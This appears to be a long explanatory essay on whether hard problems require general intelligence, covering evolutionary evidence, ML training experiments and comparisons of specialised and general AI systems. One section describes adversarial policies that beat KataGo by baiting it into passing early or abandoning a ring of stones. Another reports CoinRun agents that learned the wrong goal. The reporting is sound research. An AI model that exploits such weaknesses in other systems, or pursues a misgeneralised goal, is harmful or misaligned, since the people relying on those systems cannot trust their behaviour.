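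### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Natural selection produced general intelligence in humans without aiming for it, which suggests that a training process might do so too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in 2012. An observer selection effect weakens it, because any species able to ask how it evolved will find intelligence in its own ancestry, however unlikely that outcome was.

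Suppose that general intelligence evolves either on one in ten planets with life or on only one in a billion, and that the universe has enough planets for it to evolve somewhere in either case. At either rate, observers will find that their own lineage evolved it. If observers somewhere are certain to see this, seeing it doesn't help them tell which rate is correct.

Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. On one view, which Shulman and Bostrom also consider, we are more likely to live in a universe with more observers like us. If the two universes have the same number of planets, the first contains 100 million times as many intelligent species, so our existence is very strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But the same rule would have made us nearly certain that the universe is enormous even before anyone looked through a telescope, and many philosophers find that hard to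 accept.

The timing of events may give evidence that depends less on this dispute. The physicist Brandon Carter considered what happens if intelligence requires several steps, each so improbable that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they are spread fairly evenly over the habitable period. With four such steps in 5.5 billion years, roughly the time from the Earth's formation until it becomes uninhabitable, the average gap is 1.1 billion years. The chance that a given step follows the previous one within six million years is less than half a per cent.

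Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees at least six million years ago, so an extremely improbable step is unlikely to have first become possible then and happened soon afterwards. But the step could have been possible for much longer, perhaps ever since animals had complex brains. Carter's model also assumes that the chance of a step stays constant, whereas a change in climate or diet might suddenly have made an improbable development easy.

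Richard Ngo imagines giving another species as many neurons as a human has, without making its head heavier or using more energy, and letting its brain evolve for 100 million years while its body stays the same. He expects most species to become better at what they already do without discovering advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Many are too solitary to benefit from language, or have no limbs that could make much use of tools. Humans had large groups, long childhoods, and flexible fingers and voices, and nobody knows how many of these were necessary. Ngo's expectation is a guess, but it suggests that a large brain and a hard life may not be enough for a species to develop mathematics and science.

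### Crows, apes and octopuses

The observer selection effect guarantees only that our own lineage became intelligent, so abilities that evolved separately in other animals are better evidence than our own intelligence. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, apes use tools in the wild, and octopuses can open jars to reach food. Our lineage split from that of birds about 320 million years ago, and from that of octopuses more than 550 million years ago, when our common ancestor was probably a simple worm-like animal. Crows and octopuses therefore evolved most of their abilities independently of ours, with brains organised very differently. Apes are weaker evidence because they share almost all of our evolutionary history, including any lucky events in it.

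Octopuses are also a problem for the view that broad learning depends on long lives and copying others. Many animals hunt them, and most live for only a year or two, largely alone, without ever meeting their parents. The slow development and rich social life that Burkart and colleagues emphasise in primates and birds therefore can't have favoured flexible behaviour in octopuses.

Repeated evolution is good evidence that selection can produce considerable flexibility from different starting points. It doesn't show that selection often produces human-level intelligence, because none of these other animals has developed science or anything like human technology. Even distantly related lineages may also have inherited from a common ancestor an advantage that was itself unlikely to evolve, such as nerve cells.

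The failure of crows and octopuses to reach human-level intelligence is also hard to interpret. It seems to count against the idea that the last stretch is easy. If each of five other clever lineages had had an even chance of getting there by now, all five would have failed only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent if each had had a one-in-ten chance. But the observer selection effect may weaken this evidence. If octopuses had developed science 50 million years ago, they might have changed the world so much that humans never evolved. The first species to reach this level might therefore find that no others had, even if the last stretch were easy.

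## Training experiments with machine-learning agents

Researchers can train the same neural network many times on different tasks and then test it on tasks it was not trained on, whereas they cannot rerun the evolution of crows or humans under different conditions. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on the reachability reading, at least for the networks and amounts of training tried so far.

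### The easy-paths and hard-paths hypotheses

In 2020 Ngo argued that training on hard tasks usually doesn't lead to general intelligence. The systems trained to play chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft were no use outside their own game, though people had expected these games to require general intelligence. Ngo thought this was because training directly rewards only performance on the training task, not the ability to do other tasks. Large networks can even memorise random answers, so they can often succeed without finding any general principle.

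Ngo asked how much better a generally intelligent system would do in a training environment than other systems, and how easily training could find such a system. These questions roughly match the optimality and reachability readings. According to the *easy paths hypothesis*, in many environments general intelligence does much better and training can reach it through a series of small improvements. According to the *hard paths hypothesis*, such environments are rare, and training usually gets stuck at narrow skills, even when the environment includes many separate tasks. In that case, researchers would have to discover which features of an environment make general intelligence easier to reach. His candidates included competition between many agents, realistic simulations and certain kinds of human feedback.

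The writer Gwern Branwen objected that environments weren't holding AI research back. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of an accurate simulator, agents still played many existing video games badly, and OpenAI had trained its new language model, GPT-3, without getting through all the text it had collected. Ngo replied that what mattered was whether different environments would bring researchers closer to general intelligence, not whether they had run out of unsolved ones. This answers the objection, but GPT-3 itself was a bigger problem for Ngo's argument.

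Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, said the hard paths hypothesis was one of the main reasons he expected AGI later than many of his colleagues. But GPT-3 could do so many different things that he had started to think the right environment might not be very hard to design. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. He still saw a weaker version of the old pattern in it, because GPT-3 handled language well though it arguably could not reason.

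Language models have since become much better at reasoning, so that comparison now looks too pessimistic. But their improvement doesn't show that predicting text alone would have been enough, because developers have added other kinds of training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, became good at reasoning through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on problems whose answers a program can check.

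Language models also don't show that training on one hard task leads to general intelligence, because predicting the next word is in effect many tasks. The text includes proofs, recipes, arguments and computer programs, and each takes different knowledge to predict well. Their success is therefore good evidence that broad training can produce broad ability, while the record of chess and Go programs is still good evidence that narrow training usually doesn't.

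### Go programs against unfamiliar opponents

Training on a narrow task can leave gaps even within that task. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacking programs learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and they could use its network while planning their moves.

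The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training. Training the attacker took only 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, but the attack worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. After the researchers blocked this attack, they found a stronger one. The second attacker got KataGo to leave a large ring of its stones unprotected, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 per cent even when KataGo examined about ten million positions before each move.

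These attackers were so bad at Go that amateurs could beat them, but their trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs. Human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The retrained KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers then spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the final version of KataGo, won 81 per cent of games against it, but did worse when KataGo searched further ahead. The researchers also built a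 Go program around a different type of neural network, and it too lost to the same kind of attack.

Most of the new attacks also used rings, but the rings differed in size or in the stones inside them. People who understand one such attack find the others no harder to stop, but KataGo had to learn to stop each variant almost separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is responsible, because an agent that trains only against an equally strong opponent with the same tendencies has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

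As of 2024, none of the tested programs could reliably resist an opponent that had studied its weaknesses. If solving a game means meeting that stricter standard, rather than beating the best humans, these results make it more plausible that general intelligence is necessary. But a general system would not necessarily do better. Tseng and colleagues point out that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. Human players protect themselves by working out why they lost a game and playing differently in the next one. A network with fixed weights can do this only if its training has given it a way to learn during use.

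### New levels of the same game

A trained agent can fail when a game changes even slightly. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game with software-generated levels, which lets researchers train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones, and even those trained on thousands still did worse on new levels than on familiar ones. In 2020 the researchers extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 such games, and found that agents often needed to train on thousands of levels before they played new ones about as well as familiar ones.

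A new level can also reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents could still jump over obstacles, but during training there had been no difference between getting the coin and reaching the end.

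A CoinRun agent trained on thousands of levels still can't play a different game. But these experiments show that with more varied training, an agent can learn a skill that works on new levels instead of just memorising routes. Other experiments have measured how much variety this takes.

### From memorised tasks to new ones

In 2021 Ngo suggested that memorisation and general intelligence lie on a continuum. A network that has to memorise more and more patterns must eventually use what the patterns have in common, and if they come from the real world, the network gradually builds a model of that world. He admitted he had come to this view only after seeing what the GPT models could do.

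*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested something similar in a very simple setting. In each task, a hidden rule multiplies each of eight numbers by its own multiplier, sums the products and adds random noise. The network, a small transformer (the type behind most language models), sees a list of up to 16 examples and predicts each answer from the examples before it. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so it can adapt to a new rule only through in-context learning.

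The best possible method for the training tasks stores the multipliers from all of them and averages these, giving the most influence to the tasks that best fit the examples so far. The best possible method for new tasks of the same kind is ridge regression, which estimates the multipliers from the examples alone and shrinks the estimates slightly towards zero.

Suppose there is only one multiplier, and it was 1 in one training task and −1 in the other. In a new task it is 2, and the network is given four examples in which an input of 1 gave an answer of 2. For another input of 1, the memorising method predicts almost exactly 1, because that is the closest multiplier from training. Ridge regression predicts about 1.9 at the noise level used in the experiment.

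Raventós and colleagues measured the average squared difference between a trained network's predictions and those of each method. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks increased, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

The threshold was between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, or roughly 16,000 and 33,000. Just below it, training on more examples of the same tasks made the network less like ridge regression. Above it, the extra examples made the network more like ridge regression and better at new tasks, which is surprising because the memorising method would have had a lower training error. Training can therefore produce a solution that is more general or more specialised than the best one. These networks settled on a more general method when memorising would have been better, whereas some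 of Lange and Sprekeler's networks settled on a fixed routine when learning would have been slightly better.

The threshold depends on the network and the task. A smaller network needed only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, presumably because it had less room to memorise them. Penalising large weights also lowered the threshold but worsened performance. Each time the researchers doubled the number of inputs, from eight to 16 and then to 32, the threshold only about doubled, although the number of possible rules grew exponentially. A network can therefore learn a general method after seeing only a tiny fraction of the tasks to which the method applies.

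Later work suggests that this result extends beyond one experiment. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the threshold also exists when the training tasks resemble one another in structured ways, and that it doesn't depend on the tasks used in testing. According to *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), task variety also speeds up training, because a network first learns what the tasks have in common and can then learn their differences much faster.

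Even above the threshold, the network can only do linear regression, so it is less specialised but still far from general intelligence. The researchers don't know how to count the tasks in a large collection of text or where the threshold for language might be.

### When memorising wins

A network that has learned a general method may not keep it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on regression and two other types of task. When trained on a moderate number of tasks, the networks first learned a general method but later switched to memorising those tasks, which made them worse at new ones.

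They explain this as a trade-off between error and complexity. In their model, a network's preference for memorising is

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising method's error is on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for how much more complex that method is. The constants γ and α depend on the setting. When η is negative, the network mostly uses the general method, and when η is positive, it mostly memorises.

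Early in training, N is small and the penalty outweighs the difference in error, so the network uses the simpler, general method. As N grows, the difference in error matters more, and the network eventually switches to memorising. Adding tasks delays the switch because there is more to memorise. If α were one half, for example, doubling the penalty would make the switch happen four times as late. After fitting only a few constants, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict very accurately how far each network had moved from one method to the other. They also found that wider networks memorised more, which suggests that simplicity matters less in larger networks.

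Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to the general method, and the threshold of their smaller network didn't move when they trained it four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues, however, found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, so the threshold may depend partly on when the researchers stop training. But if there are so many tasks that the two methods give nearly the same answers, the switch to memorising could take so long that it never happens in practice.

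Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated the timing without fitting any constants. In their setting, each document has one topic, and each topic has its own frequency for every word. The general method counts how often each word has appeared so far in the document and adds one to each count. If the vocabulary has 32 words and "rain" is four of the first ten words in a document, the method gives "rain" a probability of 5/42, about 12 per cent, of coming next. The specialised method stores the word frequencies for every training topic, so it only has to identify the document's topic.

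A network needs the same amount of data to learn the general method however many topics there are. To learn the specialised method, it needs many more words of training text than there are frequencies. With 512 topics and 32 words, there are about 16,000 frequencies, and doubling the number of topics would double the text needed. Trained transformers closely matched these calculations. At first they improved on both familiar and new topics, but with enough text they got worse on new topics while still improving on familiar ones.

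The training text here contains only the 512 topics, so a sufficiently powerful network trained for long enough must end up with the specialised method. General methods appear because they are simpler and need less data to learn. Ordinary text may be so varied that developers stop training long before memorising would take over, which would help explain why language models have stayed so general. However, these experiments used tiny networks and artificial data, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to language models.

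### Adapting to new games within minutes

In 2023 Jakob Bauer and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in a simulated three-dimensional world with an enormous number of possible tasks. Software varied the landscape, objects, goals and hidden rules for what happens when objects touch. The agent had several attempts at each task, and a large transformer served as its memory, so it could try something in one attempt and use the result in the next. The training program chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability.

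The agent AdA adapted to new human-designed tasks within minutes, about as quickly as human players. It improved over a few attempts without any change to its weights, and it did better with a larger network, a longer memory and more varied training.

AdA's ability to experiment is a much better example of plasticity than a Go program's fixed policy. It also counts against a strong version of the hard paths hypothesis, because training on many separate tasks led to a fairly general way of learning. But all of AdA's tasks shared the same physics and controls, and the researchers designed their variety and order to encourage adaptation. So AdA shows that people can build an environment with an easy path to this kind of ability, but Ngo's main worry was that few environments have such a path unless someone builds it in.

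### Training one agent to use several programs

Variety can also hinder learning. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate ordinary computer programs using the screen, mouse and keyboard. The starting model completed 11.3 per cent of the test tasks. It then practised on tasks that a second model made up, while a third judged each step.

The researchers trained one specialist for each of five programs and one generalist on all five at once. The generalist did slightly worse on average. They built a second generalist by first training a fresh model to imitate about 3,500 successful attempts by the specialists, a process called distillation, and then letting it practise on all five programs. The figures are percentages of test tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

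| Program | Five specialists | Generalist trained directly | Generalist distilled, then trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code (programming) | 37.7 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| GIMP (image editing) | 38.5 | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Impress (presentations) | 22.0 | 19.9 | 22.7 |
| VLC (video player) | 33.3 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Writer (documents) | 29.0 | 26.1 | 31.8 |
| Average | 32.2 | 30.6 | 34.5 |

Distillation alone wasn't enough, as the second generalist averaged only 27.9 per cent before further practice. Sun and colleagues think it eventually beat the specialists because what it learned in one program helped it in the others.

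This is a direct counterexample to the idea that a generalist must do worse than specialists of the same size, but the evidence is weak. Judging by the success rates, there were only about 136 test tasks, so the second generalist completed about three more than the specialists, and the first about two fewer. The second generalist also had an extra round of practice, although the specialists had mostly stopped improving by the end of their own practice. All the agents scored far below the human average of 74.5 per cent. The table shows only how the generalists did on programs they had practised with.

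If the result holds up, the order of training matters as well as its content, because training on all five programs from the start missed a general solution that was better than the specialists.

*DIVE* (2026) tested how well an agent based on a language model could use unfamiliar tools. In one comparison, the researchers used 12,000 training examples and widened the range of tools from one field, finance, to four. In another, they increased the number of examples to 48,000 but kept the same tools for searching and browsing the web. Widening the range of tools improved the agent's use of unfamiliar tools more than quadrupling the data did. The resulting agent also matched or beat specialist agents on the tests those agents were built for, without any training for those tests. But on one particularly demanding test with new tools for each task, it improved only from almost zero to 8.3 points.

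### Learning that continues after training

AdA and the regression networks adapted with fixed weights, so they could cope only with changes their training had prepared them for. An agent that has to adapt to a changing world for years might need to keep changing its weights, as animals' brains keep changing their connections.

Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network trained by ordinary methods on a long series of tasks gradually loses its ability to learn new ones, until it learns no better than a much simpler network. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it acquires new ones. Dohare's team largely prevented the loss of plasticity with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small number of the network's least useful units to random values so that it always has fresh units to learn with.

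Training a new agent from scratch on each task can work even better. In 2025 Hongjoon Ahn and colleagues found that agents often learn a task less well after practising a different one, and that existing methods for preserving a network's ability to learn don't solve this. They had more success with an agent that starts over on each new task and a second network that imitates it while keeping what earlier agents had learned. As in Sun and colleagues' experiment, a narrow learner masters each task first, and a broader system then brings together what was learned.

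Training an agent on varied tasks might help it handle new ones, since they should seem more familiar. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, using a grid world where an agent has to find objects and combine them in the right order to make a target object. They could vary the map, the objects and the structure of the recipe separately.

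The agent trained on one set of tasks, then switched once to another. The more maps, objects or recipe structures the first set included, the closer the agent's initial success on the second set was to the level it had already reached. Greater variety in the recipes also made the agent better at the first set after it had trained on the second.

The researchers then gave agents ten sets of tasks in a row. When each set had 16 maps and 16 recipe structures, the agent's success rate at the end of a set rose from about 69 per cent for the first set to 94 per cent for the tenth. An agent given 256 of each started every new set well but then hardly improved, and it reached only 81 per cent on the tenth. Its success rate on the first set rose from 77 to 93 per cent without further practice on that set. Seth and colleagues conclude that this agent kept learning what all the tasks had in common but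 became worse at learning what was particular to the current set.

Practice may explain part of the difference, because the more varied sets contained 65,536 combinations of map and recipe and the less varied ones only 256. But the agent's later success on the first set shows that it could do better on tasks of this kind. The pattern persisted with larger networks, a transformer memory and a different simulated world, and neither continual backpropagation nor continued practice on old tasks removed it. The researchers tried these remedies only one at a time, mostly with three runs each, so a combination might still work.

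Variety therefore seems to give an agent in a changing environment a good start under new conditions, but too much variety can prevent it from adapting fully to them. This problem hardly arises for most current AI models, because developers usually fix the weights before releasing them. Such a model can still learn in context, but it loses what it has learned when the conversation or task ends, unless the software around it saves the information.

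## Specialised and general AI systems compared on the same tasks

Training experiments mostly use small networks and artificial tasks. Companies and competition entrants have built full-sized versions of both specialised and general systems for the same hard tasks, which allows a more direct comparison. The general systems are large language models, which will attempt almost any task a person can express in words or pictures. They are less general than people in some ways but far more general than a chess engine.

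### Programming contests

In 2024 OpenAI built o1-ioi, a specialised model for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It started with o1, a general reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering), and trained it further on difficult programming problems. In the contest, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. A procedure that OpenAI wrote for the IOI then grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs.

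OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, which used the contest procedure, with early versions of o1's successor, o3, which did not. Codeforces is a website that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score (out of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | not reported |
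| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

A gap of 510 points on a chess-type rating scale means o3 should do better than o1-ioi about 95 per cent of the time. o3 also scored above the IOI's gold-medal threshold of about 360 points. Of the 1,024 programs o3 wrote for each problem, OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program and use it to check its fast one, which replaced part of the hand-written procedure.

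o3's advantage over o1-ioi doesn't show that a general model beats a specialist of the same generation, because OpenAI had trained o3 with far more computation than o1, the model o1-ioi was built on. OpenAI also tested o3 after the contest, whereas o1-ioi competed live. Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and the improvement from o1 to o3 was about twice as large. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi scored 362, so it had often written a good program but failed to select it.

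General models have since kept their lead over specialised ones. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that its general reasoning models, with no training specific to the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants. A month later, its models solved all 12 problems from the world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which is for university teams.

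### Olympiad mathematics

Specialised systems led general ones in mathematics until 2025. In January 2024, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. A language model trained only on geometry suggested extra points and lines, and a logic program worked out what followed from them. That July, AlphaGeometry 2 and a second system, AlphaProof, scored 28 of 42 points on that year's olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours.

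In July 2025, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its model's answers. Google had prepared its model for the task by giving it a collection of good solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems.

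Specialised systems had improved too. Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which write proofs in Lean that a computer can check, also solved five of the six problems, though Seed-Prover needed extra time after the contest. General models had therefore caught up with the specialised systems in score but had not clearly passed them.

By September 2026, general models were working on research mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. OpenAI measured the score itself, but it has published the proof, so mathematicians can check it.

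### Grid puzzles

Chollet's grid puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, are a harder test for specialised systems because each task has a new rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is more difficult, although each of its tasks was solved by at least two untrained people.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a specialised network with only seven million parameters (adjustable numbers). It produces a first answer, then alternately revises its intermediate working and the answer for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37 and 5 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model, scored 16 and 1 per cent. The much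 larger Grok 4 did better than all three, with 67 and 16 per cent.

The method needed a separate network for each kind of puzzle. The version that did best on hard Sudokus solved 87 per cent of them but none of the mazes. Another version solved 85 per cent of the mazes but only 75 per cent of the Sudokus. The language models in the comparison scored zero on both, but they had to work in text alone. A model that can run code could write an ordinary search program that solves any standard Sudoku almost instantly.

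Later work on such networks made much more progress on puzzles with fixed rules than on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) cites a related network that solves 99.9 per cent of the hard Sudokus. The paper's own improved design gained 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2, which would put it at about 8 per cent on the latter. General models reached 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 within a year of the original tiny network's publication, according to OpenAI's own table.

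The table below combines results from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The figure in the last row is OpenAI's. A scaffold is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Cost per task solved |
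|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | NVARC, best purpose-built contest entry | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold that refines its answers | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29 |
| Feb 2026 | Search scaffold around commercial models | 72.9% | $38.99 | $53 |
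| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | not given | not given |

In late 2025 the specialist solved fewer tasks but cost far less per task solved. Its cost advantage has since shrunk. Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that anyone can download, later scored 42.4 per cent at $0.45 per task, or $1.06 per task solved.

#### The same hardware for everyone

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) made the fairest comparison on these puzzles. Every system had to run offline on four modest graphics processors and finish 240 hidden tasks within 12 hours, an average of three minutes per task.

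| System | Parameters | Starting score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, specialised in grids | 4 billion | 29.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, general | 27 billion | 26.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, general | 125 billion | not given | 56.7 |

The general models outperformed the specialist, but only after Nguyen and Trinh had adapted them. Qwen3.8-27B started slightly behind the specialist. Most of its gain came from using the 12 hours better. Every puzzle got one long attempt before any got a second, and the model wrote a program to check its answer against the examples. The specialist is also partly general, since its developers made it by retraining a small general language model. It trains again on the examples in each new task.

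Systems tested on equal hardware can still differ hugely in training cost. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the Tiny Recursive Model for ARC-AGI in about three days on four processors, which would cost less than $1,000 to rent. Companies spend many millions on a large general model. *ARCANA* (2026) reports 32.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for a purpose-built system with 48 million parameters, although this is its developers' own measurement. Nobody has spent as much on an ARC specialist as on a leading general model, so even the general models' large lead doesn't prove that reaching 95 per cent requires general intelligence.

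### Chess, proteins and weather

Specialised systems still lead clearly in chess. In Kaggle's August 2025 chess tournament for general language models, o3 won every game. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, estimated its rating at about 1200, roughly that of a casual club player. Stockfish, a chess engine that runs on a phone, would beat Carlsen almost every time. Later general models probably play better than o3, but nobody has shown one that comes close to Stockfish without help.

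Transformers, the architecture behind language models, can play strong chess with the right training. In 2024 DeepMind trained one on ten million games in which the chess engine Stockfish had evaluated the moves. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, without looking ahead. General models lack that training, and there is little reason to provide it because Stockfish is free.

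In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. In 2024 AlphaFold 3 extended these predictions to proteins bound to DNA, drugs and other molecules. Biologists can use a general model to explain what a protein does or plan an experiment, but they still run AlphaFold or a similar program to get atomic coordinates.

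In weather forecasting, the main competing systems are specialised, some based on physics and others trained on past weather. DeepMind's GraphCast, which was trained on about 40 years of records, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. In 2023 it beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Since February 2025 the European weather centre has run its own trained model alongside its physics-based one. Language models answer questions about next week's weather by looking up forecasts from these specialised systems.

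Some breadth helps in weather forecasting. Microsoft's Aurora was trained on many kinds of weather and climate data before its developers adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks, and it beat the established forecasts on most measures. Records of air pollution are fairly scarce, so it helps to start with a network already trained to predict how the atmosphere moves. But Aurora is still limited to the Earth's atmosphere and oceans.

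Learned weather models can fail when the environment changes. In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data, and the model badly underestimated such storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the model could still forecast some of them there, because its training data included similar storms elsewhere. A physics-based forecast has less trouble with unprecedented storms because the same equations apply to storms of any strength. A system without general intelligence can therefore cope with change if its rules cover the new case.

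### General models that use or build specialists

A general model can match a specialist by using it as a tool. An assistant that sends each chess position to Stockfish plays as well as Stockfish, and can also explain the moves and do unrelated tasks such as booking flights. The combination may be a better product than either system alone, but it doesn't support the claim that hard problems require general intelligence, because the specialised program still solves the hard problem.

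A general model can also write its own specialised tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on unfamiliar games in which Astra could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Each program was narrow, but a general system wrote it, much as IBM's engineers built Deep Blue. Unlike those engineers, Astra both writes the programs and uses them to play during a single game.

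AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines a general language model with an automatic test. The model proposes changes to a program, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method since 1969 had needed 49. AlphaTensor, DeepMind's specialised system for this kind of problem, had not managed that in 2022. The model's broad knowledge of code probably helped, but AlphaEvolve also depends heavily on the selection process, which works only if a computer can score the candidates. The final product is a short, specialised procedure.

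#### Mixtures of experts

Many large models contain specialised parts. In a mixture-of-experts network, each layer has many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 512 experts per layer and uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters at a time.

Nguyen and Trinh had to remove some of these experts to free memory for longer reasoning. The experts that mattered most for programming differed substantially from those the model used most often on grid puzzles, so the experts are somewhat specialised. But accuracy fell when they chose which experts to keep solely by how often the model used them on the puzzles, which suggests that some rarely used experts were still important. In 2024, the French company Mistral examined its own mixture-of-experts model and found no obvious specialisation by subject.

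Mixture-of-experts networks show that a general system can save computation by using only part of itself at a time, but not that separate specialists would do as well. An expert in such a network is not a specialised solution, because it cannot do any task by itself. The router and the layers that all inputs share are also useless without the experts.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests adaptation more directly than the grid puzzles. Each environment is a small turn-based game with no instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. At first, the best general models scored below 1 per cent. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, and in September Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on its scaffold.

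ARC Prize's Standard scaffold is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. These are some of the results, with the cost of each full run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
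|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Astra did better using the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than using the Standard scaffold with the most reasoning. This makes sense in a game whose rules the player has to discover, because a player that loses most of its earlier thinking after each move must keep reconstructing what it knew from its notes.

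Chollet's distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* helps decide whether the Provider Adapter turns Astra into a specialised system. He rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. OpenAI's memory features meet that standard.

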